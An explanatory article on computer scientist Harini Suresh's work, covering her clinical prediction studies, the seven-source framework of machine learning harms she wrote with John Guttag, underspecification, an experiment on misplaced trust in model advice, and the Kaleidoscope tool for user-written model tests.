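# Harini Suresh on sources of harm in machine learning

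## Who is Harini Suresh, and what led her to study harm in machine learning?

Harini Suresh is an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University. She studies how machine learning systems harm people, and how the people they affect could have more say in building them. In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in existing data and applies them to new cases. Her best-known work is a framework, written with John Guttag of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that traces harm from these systems to seven points between collecting the data and using the finished model. She does most of her research with others, and she came to the subject through medicine.

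### Career

As an eighth-grader in Indiana, Suresh wanted to know why her mother had developed an allergy to spicy food, and a professor at nearby Purdue University eventually let her test her ideas. She told this story in MIT News' *Building AI systems that make fair decisions* (2018). She went to MIT intending to study only biology, took a computer science class, and earned a bachelor's there in 2016, a master's in 2017 and a doctorate in February 2023.

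Guttag advised Suresh from 2017, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who works on data visualization, joined him later. Both supervised her doctoral thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (2023). Catherine D'Ignazio, who runs MIT's Data + Feminism Lab, sat on the thesis committee, and Suresh's home page lists her as a third adviser. Suresh also interned for a couple of summers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. There she studied biases in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent what words mean.

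After MIT, she was a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell with Emma Pierson, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy, where she studied the limits of public participation in general-purpose AI. She joined the Brown faculty in 2024 and runs the Data in Society Collective, or DISCO Lab. She started with hospital data and now, according to her biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, works with journalists, activists and mental health practitioners.

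### The machine learning life cycle

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) organize their framework around the machine learning life cycle, which runs from collecting data through building and testing a model to using it in the world. They walk through these stages with an invented system that helps a lender decide who gets a loan.

The team building the system first picks a target population, the people the system is meant to cover. That could be everyone in the state, or only people who have applied for loans before. The team can't collect records on all of them, so it uses a sample. For each person in the sample, it records features, such as income, occupation and debts, and a label, which is the answer the model will learn to predict. The label might be whether the person repaid an earlier loan. That label is incomplete, even though it looks like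 an obvious choice, because nobody can know whether the people lenders turned down would have repaid.

Next the team cleans the data and splits it. With data on 1,000 people, the team might use 600 as training data, 100 to compare candidate models, and the last 300 as test data, left untouched until the end. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions for the 600 come close to their known labels. The team then tests the model on the 300 to estimate how well it predicts labels for new people.

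A loan model can make two kinds of errors. A false negative is rejecting a deserving applicant, and a false positive is approving someone who then fails to repay. Applicants care more about the first and lenders about the second, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose the cutoff for approval. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

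The last step is deployment. The team builds a screen for loan officers and perhaps a way for applicants to appeal, and the model starts scoring its use population, the people who actually apply. They may not resemble the 1,000 in the sample.

An allocative harm withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups, such as when a system wrongly refuses them loans. A representational harm stigmatizes or stereotypes them. Suresh and Guttag take these terms from Solon Barocas and colleagues. In the first version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), they apply them to a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when people search for African American names. The harm is allocative if the advertisements lead to discrimination against loan applicants, but even if nobody loses a loan, the advertisements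 cause representational harm by spreading a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag think allocative harm gets most of the attention partly because it is easier to measure.

### Predicting treatment in intensive care

Suresh's first major study, *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding with Deep Neural Networks* (Suresh, Hunt and colleagues, 2017), used messy hospital records to try to predict when intensive-care patients would start or stop treatment. It uses none of this vocabulary. The project was also her master's thesis, under the MIT computer scientist Peter Szolovits. Its technology, small neural networks built from scratch for one job, is now dated.

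The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized records from one Boston hospital. The 2017 team used 34,148 intensive-care stays. Each stay included a few fixed facts such as age and sex, 29 vital signs and lab results over time, and staff notes, which a program summarized as a mix of 50 topics. The model took six hours of a patient's record, skipped the next six to leave staff time to act, and predicted what would happen in the four after that. Sliding this window along every record gave 1,154,101 examples, and invasive ventilation (a machine breathing for the patient through a tube) began in only 0.5% of them. Other researchers later used MIMIC-III for similar predictions in *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022).

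With events that rare, plain accuracy is useless, because a model that always answers "no" would be right 99.5% of the time. The team used a score known as AUC instead. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case in which the event happened above a random case in which it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the start of each treatment, Suresh and colleagues compared their networks with logistic regression, a standard and much simpler statistical method:

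| Treatment starting | Logistic regression (AUC) | Best neural network (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive ventilation | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Non-invasive ventilation | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Colloid fluids | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Crystalloid fluids | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The team clearly improved on earlier research for ventilation, but not for vasopressors. The best previous results on a general intensive-care population, with gaps of four and eight hours, were 0.67 and 0.66 for ventilation, compared with the team's 0.75. For vasopressors they were 0.78 and 0.74, so the team's 0.77 at six hours is about what one would expect. Much of the improvement on ventilation came from a simple change in how the team represented the data. Rounding each reading to its distance from the average, and marking missing readings explicitly, raised one network's score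 from 0.61 to 0.75.

The team also wanted doctors to see what the predictions depended on, so they replaced one feature at a time with random noise and measured how far the AUC fell. Vital signs and lab results mattered most for ventilators and vasopressors, and the topics of the written notes mattered most for the milder treatments, where the team suspected that clinicians use more discretion.

The labels came from records of which treatments patients got, which can differ from the treatments they needed. MIT News' *Using machine learning to improve patient care* (2017) nonetheless described the system as determining which treatments are needed. The team saw a hint of the difference in its finding that time of day helped to predict when patients would come off vasopressors, possibly because staff were leaving them on the drugs longer than necessary.

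### The lab meeting

In an interview for Brown CS News' *Harini Suresh Joins Brown CS As Assistant Professor* (2023), Suresh traced her change of direction to a group meeting about predicting pain management from doctors' notes. She was finishing a project that used health records to predict the need for certain interventions, which fits the 2017 study. Someone at the meeting warned that people often perceive women and racial minorities to be in less pain than they are, and that the notes probably reflect this. Suresh immediately recognized this as true, but she "just hadn't yet connected the dots" to her own work. Soon afterwards she was reading about the sociotechnical side of machine learning, which treats technology and the people, institutions and power around it as one system, and she decided to make it the subject of her doctorate.

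The warning fitted the 2017 model fairly closely. One of the note topics that helped it predict ventilation has "pain" as its most probable word, and also includes "morphine" and "relief". If staff wrote about pain differently for different patients, that difference became part of the model's input. The published results could not have revealed it, because Suresh and colleagues counted 14,842 women and 2,433 Black patients in their data but gave only one score per task for all patients combined in their main results.

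### One model for different patients

Her next clinical study took up the question of what a single score hides. There are two separate reasons why one model can serve a group badly, and the simpler one is a shortage of data. Training minimizes average error. If group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the records and the model's average error on it is $L_k$, training minimizes

$$\sum_k p_k L_k$$

and a group with a 5% share can do quite badly without moving the total much. The other reason is that the same measurements can mean different things in different patients. Men and women with similar underlying conditions, for instance, may show different symptoms and get worse in different ways. A model that applies one rule to everyone then settles on a compromise, or follows whichever group is largest. More records won't fix that as long as everyone shares the rule. Training a separate model for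 each group has its own cost, since each model then has fewer patients to learn from and has to rediscover whatever the groups have in common.

Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018) tried an intermediate approach in *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*. They used MIMIC-III again to predict which of 32,686 adults would die in hospital, counting a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only note as a death. The model used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict deaths from hour 36 onwards.

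The team grouped patients using patterns in their data instead of choosing the groups in advance. A neural network compressed the record of each patient's first day into 100 numbers, from which it could roughly reconstruct the original. A clustering method then grouped patients with similar numbers, and three groups worked best. The team then trained a single prediction model with a first layer shared by all patients and a separate final part for each group, which learned only from that group's patients. This is called multitask learning, with each group as a "task".

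| Group | Patients | Had the outcome | AUC, one model for all | AUC, separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,862 | 3.4% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 6,434 | 1.7% | 0.811 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 14,390 | 12.4% | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Average of the three groups | | | 0.809 | 0.823 |
| All patients pooled | 32,686 | 7.0% | 0.852 | 0.858 |

The gains are small but statistically significant, and every group shares in them. Fully separate models did significantly worse throughout.

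In the column for the ordinary model, the pooled score of 0.852 is higher than the score for any of the three groups. This can happen because the pooled score also counts comparisons between patients from different groups. Patients in group 2 died at more than seven times the rate of those in group 1, so a model can rank many such pairs correctly just by telling the groups apart. Picking out who will die among patients who already look alike is much harder and closer to what a doctor on one ward needs, but most papers reported only the pooled score.

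The method was less convincing as a remedy. When the team gave the model 48 hours of data and had it predict deaths from hour 72 onward, the advantage vanished, and on some measures the ordinary model did better. They attributed this to sparse data, since hospitals run most routine tests on the first day. Simply grouping patients by the care unit that first admitted them gave a higher pooled AUC at 24 hours (0.866) than the groups found by the computer, though it too failed at 48 hours. Rearranging a model's outputs also cannot correct a record that understates someone's pain. The groups were based on physiology, and Suresh and colleagues did not report how the model did for women or for Black patients, so the study did not resolve the worry raised in the lab meeting.

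By then Suresh was treating these as different problems. She recalled the lab meeting years later, but her April 2018 interview with MIT News supports her account. In that interview, she gave "women tend to receive less pain treatment" as an example of biased data, and distinguished this from having too little data on a group. She also warned against reducing fairness to an equation. In the first version of the framework, from January 2019, Suresh and Guttag list the pain medication a doctor prescribes as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know, in this case how much pain the patient is in.

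## What are the seven sources of harm, and what does each one call for?

Suresh and Guttag find the explanation people often give for a harmful model, that its data is biased, too vague to act on, though not false. It would cover both doctors' notes that understate some patients' pain and a dataset with too few women in it. It also treats a dataset as a fixed object rather than the product of a long series of human choices, and it leaves out problems that arise after the team has its data.

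They make the point with two hypothetical cases. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker, who is hiring lab technicians, trains a model on résumés and the ratings that people gave the candidates. It picks women much less often than men. He too collects many more examples of women, but the model behaves just as before.

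For example, suppose half of all men and half of all women are qualified, and the raters approve 90% of the qualified men, 60% of the qualified women, and nobody else. The labels then mark 45% of men as suitable (0.5 × 0.9) but only 30% of women (0.5 × 0.6). This 15-point gap comes from the raters' prejudice, so it stays the same however many labels he collects. More labels reduce only random error. If the true rate is 50%, the typical sampling error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / n}$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 people and 0.5 points for 10,000. With 10,000 women in the data, the model learns the raters' prejudice more precisely.

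### The life cycle as a chain of functions

Suresh and Guttag write the life cycle as a series of functions, so that one can say where in the chain a problem lies. Let $X$ be what a team would ideally know about people, and $Y$ what it wants to predict, such as whether a candidate is qualified. Usually nobody can observe these directly. The steps are then:

- Sampling, $s$, picks the $n$ people in the dataset from the $N$ people in the target population.
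- Measurement turns the ideal quantities into recorded ones. The function $r$ turns $X$ into features $X'$, and $t$ turns $Y$ into labels $Y'$.
- Training produces a function $f_{\text{actual}}$ that predicts $Y'$ from $X'$. What the team really wanted was $f_{\text{ideal}}$, which predicts $Y$ from $X$.
- Evaluation, $k$, computes a score $E$ for the model on $m$ test cases, which may come from a different source than the training data.
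- In use, $h$ turns the model's output for a new case $x$, together with outside circumstances $z$, into a real decision $d$.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$E = k(f_{\text{actual}}, X'_m, Y'_m), \qquad d = h(f_{\text{actual}}, x, z)$$

The heart-attack researcher's problem was in how the data was sampled ($s$), and she fixed it by adding data on more women. Her co-worker also added more women, but his problem was in how the labels were measured ($t$). It remained because the same raters scored the women he added.

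### Problems in the data

Historical bias arises when the world as it is or was leads to a harmful model, even when a team samples and measures that world perfectly. The example is word embeddings, which Suresh had studied at Google. Programs learn these embeddings from huge collections of text, and the embeddings associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Garg and colleagues (2018), whom Suresh and Guttag cite, found that embeddings trained on text from one decade reflect that decade's stereotypes. The fault is in $X$ and $Y$ themselves, so more data of the same kind won't help. A team could instead deliberately sample more of some cases and fewer of others so that the data no longer shows the unwanted pattern.

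Representation bias, the heart-attack researcher's problem, occurs when a sample has too little of some part of the population and the model then does badly on that part of the people it is used on. This can happen when a team chooses the wrong target population, such as people in Boston for a model meant for Indianapolis. It can also happen when the team samples unevenly, as when medical data on an infectious disease covers only people who seemed sick enough for further screening. Even a perfect sample can have few examples of a small group. If 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, a perfect sample of 1,000 contains about 50 pregnant people.

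ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labeled images, has this problem. About 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Shankar and colleagues (2017) found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries like Pakistan or India. The remedy is to change $s$ or the target population, but this assumes that $r$ and $t$ are already acceptable, an assumption that failed for the hiring model.

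Measurement bias comes from the choice or quality of proxies. A proxy can be too simple, like using grades to stand for everything that makes a student successful. It can also depend on how closely people are monitored. If a company monitors one factory more strictly than the others, it will record more errors there, which may seem to justify even stricter monitoring. A proxy can also be less accurate for some groups, as with diagnoses that depend on assessing pain.

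The main example of measurement bias is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Tools like it use arrests as a proxy for crime, but police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same behavior leads to more arrests there. COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk significantly more often than white defendants. This comparison also relies on recorded offenses to decide who reoffended, so it still partly depends on the proxy. To reduce measurement bias, a team has to change $r$ or $t$, for instance by having people who know the context do the labeling.

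### Problems in building and testing

Aggregation bias, the second of the two problems from Suresh's intensive-care work, comes from applying a single rule to groups for which the same input means different things. Patton and colleagues (2020) studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. Some emojis and hashtags had local meanings, and some phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A general model trained on all of Twitter would probably misclassify these posts. The remedy is to change $f$ so that it can treat groups differently, as the 2018 multitask model did, or to transform the data until one rule fits everyone. Ignoring group membership probably won't help, because the groups need different rules.

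Learning bias arises when a modeling choice widens gaps in performance. One such choice is training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) showed that it also weakens the influence of underrepresented groups, so the model gets worse at predicting for them. Hooker and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect when engineers shrink a model to save space, since a model with limited capacity keeps what it has learned about the most common features. The obvious remedy is to change the training objective or method, though Suresh and Guttag note that a more balanced sample could also help.

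Evaluation bias occurs when the benchmark, a shared dataset that researchers use to compare models, doesn't represent the use population. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that commercial face-analysis programs did much worse on dark-skinned women, who made up only 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark, Adience, and 4.4% in another, IJB-A. If these women make up 4.4% of a benchmark, a program could get all of them wrong and everyone else right, and still score 95.6%. A bad benchmark can do more damage than a bad training set, because many teams build their models to do well on it. A team can change $k$, by reporting more kinds of error for more groups, or it can change the test data. After the 2018 study, developers began testing on more balanced sets of faces. Neither change guarantees that a model with a good score will work well in real use, since training can produce many models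 that score the same on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

### Problems in use

Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and how people use the model. Courts have used risk scores, which are supposed to predict future crime, to help set the length of sentences. Collins (2018) describes how this can justify locking people up for longer because of their personal characteristics. Stevenson (2018) studied risk assessment in Kentucky and found that judging the tool in isolation had given people unrealistic expectations of its effects.

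The fault here is in $h$, the hardest step for a developer to change because judges and institutions largely determine it. Suresh and Guttag suggest models that people can interpret and screens that show how uncertain a prediction is. These might help users weigh the prediction against everything else they know, although Suresh later found in experiments that people easily trust wrong predictions.

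### Why there is no checklist

Suresh and Guttag leave out a table of biases and their remedies because they don't want to imply that a complete set of solutions exists, or that what works in one application will work in another.

Suresh and Guttag give the example of a model that predicts who is likely to commit a crime. Police may care most about avoiding false negatives, which would mean missing dangerous people, while residents may care more about not being wrongly flagged. Reporting better metrics is reasonable advice for both groups, but it doesn't settle which metric should take priority, so Suresh and Guttag would have domain specialists and affected people help choose. They also point out that finding the source of a problem can reveal that nobody has a workable fix, in which case it may be better not to deploy the system.

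### Versions and rival lists

The first version of the list, from January 2019, had five categories: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation and evaluation bias. Suresh and Guttag added deployment bias later that year and learning bias, for which they credit Hooker, in the 2021 version.

They also changed where they place historical bias. In the first version, they treated it, like measurement bias, as a problem with $r$ and $t$, and thought that changing the sample probably wouldn't help. By 2021 they had moved it to the population itself, which is why they now list deliberately skewed sampling as a possible remedy. I think the later account is clearly better, because historical bias, by definition, remains even when measurement is perfect.

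Other researchers group the sources of harm differently. Ntoutsi and colleagues (2020) separate problems of data generation, data collection and institutions. Mehrabi and colleagues (2021) group biases by whether they involve the data, the algorithm or the user. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides biases into systemic, statistical and human. It classes historical bias as systemic, deployment bias as human, and representation, measurement and evaluation bias as statistical. This grouping helps a team decide whether it needs a sociologist, a statistician or a psychologist. The life cycle is more useful to a team that already has a faulty model and needs to know which step to redo.

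### Who uses the framework

The NIST glossary explains deployment bias in nearly the same words as Suresh and Guttag. NIST also lists their paper under "Identification of harms" in the Playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI. The listing makes the paper recommended reading, not a required standard.

The framework has spread further in teaching. Suresh and Guttag turned it into a case study in 2021 for an MIT series that MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) describes as peer-reviewed and meant for undergraduates. MIT OpenCourseWare (2026) still lists the case study. The six-category version organizes the discussion of bias in the University at Buffalo's course notes, *Taking society into account*, and the definitions in Critical Race Digital Studies' public guide, *Types of Bias*. Readers who learned the framework from such sources may never have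 encountered learning bias. Axbom's *Diagram* redraws the 2021 chart for teaching, with Suresh and Guttag's approval.

Researchers also still cite it, including in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), on safety engineering, and *The Gold in Bias* (2026), on the design of AI systems. But a citation is weak evidence of use, because it doesn't show that a team used the framework to find a problem they would otherwise have missed.

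### Weak points

The framework seems to have drawn little direct criticism, but it has some weaknesses. One is that the categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag admit. The overlap is often not a problem. COMPAS, for example, has both measurement and deployment bias, but the two are separate, since fixing the arrest data wouldn't stop a judge from misusing the score.

Overlap between categories matters more when they call for different remedies. For example, the small number of pregnant people in the sample, 50 out of 1,000, is representation bias, for which Suresh and Guttag warn that changing the training objective may be misguided. But training also gives these people little weight because it minimizes average error. That sounds like learning bias, for which changing the objective is the recommended fix. Counting each of their records twice has the same effect on the average as doubling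 their number, although only new records add new information. The best defense of the categories is that they are meant to prompt a team to look at each step, and a team that looks at both steps here will find both options.

The word "representation" is itself ambiguous. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), Kyla Chasalow and Karen Levy argue that "representative" is just as ambiguous as "bias" and "fairness" but has had less attention. They cite the framework as one of the attempts to sort out the meanings of those two terms. The pregnancy example shows the ambiguity, since its sample matches the population exactly and still counts as having representation bias. In the framework's defense, its definition also requires that the model do worse on part of the use population, which a team can check.

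The framework also gives a team with limited time little help in deciding which problem to tackle first. NIST advises organizations to sort the risks of bias and spend their resources on those most likely to cause real harm. Suresh and Guttag could fairly answer that the order depends on the application and on whose harm counts, as in the policing example. Even without a universal ranking, they could have said more about how to judge severity or likelihood.

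Another concern is that the analysis starts after someone has decided what to predict and that a model should predict it, because the chain of functions begins with $X$ and $Y$. In a summary of its 2022 report, NIST urges people to look beyond data and machine learning processes to the social factors that shape how technology is developed. Historical and deployment bias bring society into the analysis at either end, and the analysis includes the option of not deploying, but no function in the chain represents the decision to build the system.

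### Do the categories fit large language models?

Every system in the framework's worked examples has a fairly definite job, such as approving loans or detecting heart attacks. A large language model may write code for one person and give medical advice to the next, so it has no single $Y$ and no clear use population. The framework defines deployment bias as a mismatch between a system's intended purpose and the way it is used, and it is hard to say what would count as a mismatch for a large language model.

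*LAAF* (2026), a survey about accountability for applications built on these models, lists harms that we can test the categories against. Stereotypes in a model's answers fit easily as historical bias, as they did in word embeddings. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings are a proxy for quality, like the ratings in the hiring case. Made-up facts fit less well. One could call them measurement bias, because training uses likely text as a proxy for true text, but that label is little help in fixing them.

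Other harms on the list don't fit the seven categories. A model can memorize private information from its training data and repeat it to a stranger, and none of the categories covers that leak. Learning bias covers only the unequal side effects of differential privacy, a defense against such leaks. Fraud and propaganda might count as deployment bias because the developer didn't intend those uses. But the suggested remedies, such as showing users how uncertain a prediction is, help users who want to make good decisions and don't stop someone who is trying to cheat people.

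*LAAF* also includes the environmental damage from building models and the exploitation of workers who label data. These harms occur even if nobody ever uses the model. Suresh and Guttag set out to explain harm that comes from using a model, so a company that relied on their seven categories alone would overlook both.

The best defense of the framework is to apply it to one use at a time. A hospital that wants a language model to summarize patients' records can say what a good summary is, which patients it will cover, and what doctors will do with it, so all seven questions make sense again. But the hospital may not be able to answer the ones about sampling and training, because another company made those choices and may not disclose them. It can still test the model on its own patients' records, and keep testing it. *LLM Harms* (2025), a taxonomy of harms from text-based models, recommends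 tools that audit models continuously. Such tools suit the feedback loop that Suresh and Guttag describe, where a model's decisions change the world that the next round of data comes from.

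## Why can a model pass its tests and still fail the people who use it?

Testing a model on a hospital's own patients is sensible, but a good score is weaker evidence than it seems. Suresh has worked on what such scores don't measure, and on ways for users to do some of the testing themselves.

### Many models, one score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. Suresh is one of the paper's 40 authors.

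Their simplest example is an epidemic. A standard model divides a population of $N$ people into those who can still catch the disease ($S$), those who have it ($I$) and those who have recovered. If $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{S}{N} I - \frac{I}{D}$$

At the start almost everyone can catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Suppose infections grow at 0.2 a day, doubling about every three and a half days. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days would produce this growth (0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2), and so would a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days (0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2).

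The forecasts are nothing alike. Infections peak when $S/N$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$, and the share of the population infected at that moment is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

The peak is about 30% of the population when $\beta D = 3$ and about 4.5% when $\beta D = 1.4$. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic of this kind, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which their program happened to start its search. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

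Real data can leave the same kind of ambiguity. Genetic risk models add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Some variants are so closely correlated that researchers usually pick one to represent each cluster, and almost any pick predicts equally well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed only in these picks, using records of mostly British people from the UK Biobank, a large health database. The models all did about equally well on other British people, but their results varied far more on people the team classed as non-British. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Choosing the model that did best on British people therefore gave almost no help in finding one that worked well for the others.

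Training a neural network also involves chance, because it starts from random numbers. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed that generates those numbers. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger and more accurate model, varying only the last stage of training. Then they ran stress tests, which check specific behavior that ordinary test data doesn't cover. The table gives average accuracy and, after the ±, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

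| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

On the standard test, the ResNet-50 copies have nearly identical scores (75.9% ± 0.11). On pixelated images, the spread in their scores is more than 20 times as large, and a copy's standard score doesn't predict its score on these images. BiT is much more robust on average, but its copies' scores also vary.

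Chance also affected how much a model relied on stereotypes. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, and all had similar accuracy. They then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to a sentence about a man or one about a woman, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

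The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier seemed to vary more than chance would explain on one of four skin types (p = 0.03). One such result from four tests is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

### How this differs from a mismatch

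A more familiar explanation for failure is that the training data differs from the cases the model is used on. In one study that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions had learned to rely on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious ones. Ink did predict cancer in that data, so the best-scoring model had to use it, and retraining with another seed would produce the same fault. With underspecification, a model without the fault may score just as well, but the test gives no reason to choose it.

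A team can check which problem it has by retraining the model several times and running a stress test on each copy. If every copy fails in the same way, the data probably needs to change. If some copies pass, the team can pick one of those or add a requirement to training, possibly without losing accuracy.

Underspecification doesn't fit neatly into Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm. It arises in training, like learning bias, but learning bias comes from a modeling choice that widens performance gaps, and nobody chooses a random seed for its effects. It also resembles evaluation bias, because the test misses something important, though evaluation bias concerns a poor benchmark. Reporting errors for each group, one remedy for evaluation bias, describes only the model the team tested. Another model trained by the same process might treat the groups differently, so a team should repeat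 its stress tests every time it retrains.

### When people follow wrong advice

Many systems leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) measured how well 175 adults did this in an online experiment, reported in *Misplaced Trust*. One task was to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and the other was to say which of two photographs showed more people. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a real model's recommendation, which was wrong half the time.

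| Task | Correct without advice | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58.7% | 90.7% | 21.9% |
| Crowds | 71.9% | 90.4% | 35.4% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks, even though most of them could do the tasks unaided. They were somewhat more skeptical when something looked off, such as a blurry photograph or very low model probabilities for both animals. Even then, they followed the wrong answer 72% of the time for animals and 59% for crowds.

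For some questions, the team offered short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy and its confidence in that particular answer. People who watched them tended to follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. The confidence video, which should have helped most when the model was plainly unsure, made people with strong mathematics and some machine learning knowledge more doubtful but people weak in both more trusting, though few of these differences were statistically significant. The 19 people who scored high in both subjects resisted wrong advice best, but they still sometimes followed it.

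These results cast doubt on one of Suresh and Guttag's suggestions for reducing deployment bias, showing users how uncertain a prediction is. But the experiment showed people far more errors than they would normally meet, since the crowd model was right between 72% and 93% of the time, depending on the type of photograph. If people reacted the same way to advice that was right 72% of the time, they would get about 75% correct (0.72 × 90.4 + 0.28 × 35.4), slightly better than on their own. With advice that was right 93% of the time, they would get about 87%, which is worse than the model alone. On these numbers, the model helps people on average, but people aren't much of a safeguard against its mistakes. Participants had nothing at stake, however, and a doctor with a real patient might be more careful.

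### Who an explanation is for

The same video made some people more careful and others less, so it matters who an explanation is for. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, which tries to make a model's behavior understandable, often sort their audience into "experts" and "non-experts" or by job title. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that a label like "model consumer" covers both a doctor and a patient, who know different things and may need different explanations.

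They describe people by what they know instead. Formal knowledge comes from long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the milieu, meaning the wider social setting. To try the scheme out, the team applied it to 58 papers on interpretability and counted how many discussed people with each kind of knowledge:

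| Knowledge of | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 15 | 23 | 2 |
| The data's field | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| The milieu | 4 | 10 | 13 |

The framework describes people's needs separately, on three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it. Below them are seven objectives, such as improving the model or contesting a decision, and then five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. For instance, someone turned down for a loan and a bank's auditor might both need to detect discrimination.

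Separating what people know from what they need makes gaps in the research easier to see. Patients can help engineers fix a model, because a patient who knows her own condition may spot an error that engineers would miss. Of the 58 papers, 21 dealt with improving models, but only 7 dealt with contesting a decision and 6 with finding out how a system uses a person's data. Most of the papers on those last two needs argued from law that people have them, but didn't build anything to meet them.

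The team coded the papers with its own scheme, so the good fit is only modest support for that scheme. It also left out one purpose it found, persuading the user, because that is the company's need rather than the user's. This is reasonable for a list of users' needs, but a company can design an explanation mainly to win trust, and the 2020 experiment suggests that this could work even when the model is wrong.

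### Letting users write the tests

The stress tests for underspecification only work if someone already knows what to look for. They also need suitable test data, and they assume that good behavior is the same everywhere. Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Kaleidoscope*, tried to give this job to the people who know the setting. D'Amour is one of the authors. (A 2026 effort called Project Kaleidoscope is unrelated.)

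They tried their tool on programs that flag comments for removal from Reddit, a discussion site whose communities, called subreddits, each have their own rules. For each subreddit, they loaded 15,000 real comments, a third of which moderators had removed. A user who wants to know whether a program catches insults against moderators would go through three steps:

1. **Find examples.** The user searches for "mods", and the tool sorts the matching comments into three clusters. The user picks some that fit.
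2. **Widen the set.** The tool uses embeddings of whole comments instead of single words. It averages those of the chosen comments and retrieves others close to that average, which tend to have similar meanings. The user adds those that belong and repeats the search. This turns up comments that complain about censorship without ever using the word "mods". After four or five rounds the set has 187 comments, and new results mostly repeat what is already there.
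3. **Test the program.** The user states that the program should flag these comments. In this case it flags only 34.2%.

Users can also compare two sets of comments, or change every comment in a set and see whether the program's answers change. One participant did both. Replacing "gay" with "trans" in homophobic comments made no significant difference, but the program was 25.3% less likely to flag real transphobic comments than real homophobic ones. Real attacks on the two groups evidently differ in more than one word. The replacement test isolates the effect of that word. Comparing real comments is closer to how the program will be used, but it can't show which difference between the sets matters.

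The 13 people in the user study, three of them moderators, each spent about an hour with the tool. One moderator built a set of comments about pirated films and a set of personal attacks. The program flagged only 8% of the piracy comments but 98% of the attacks. He doubted that the program would suit the film subreddit but thought it might help another he moderated, where most removed comments are insults. Another participant found that adding "Yes, I'm gay" to harmless comments raised the probability of removal by 26.2% in one program and 52.4% in the other.

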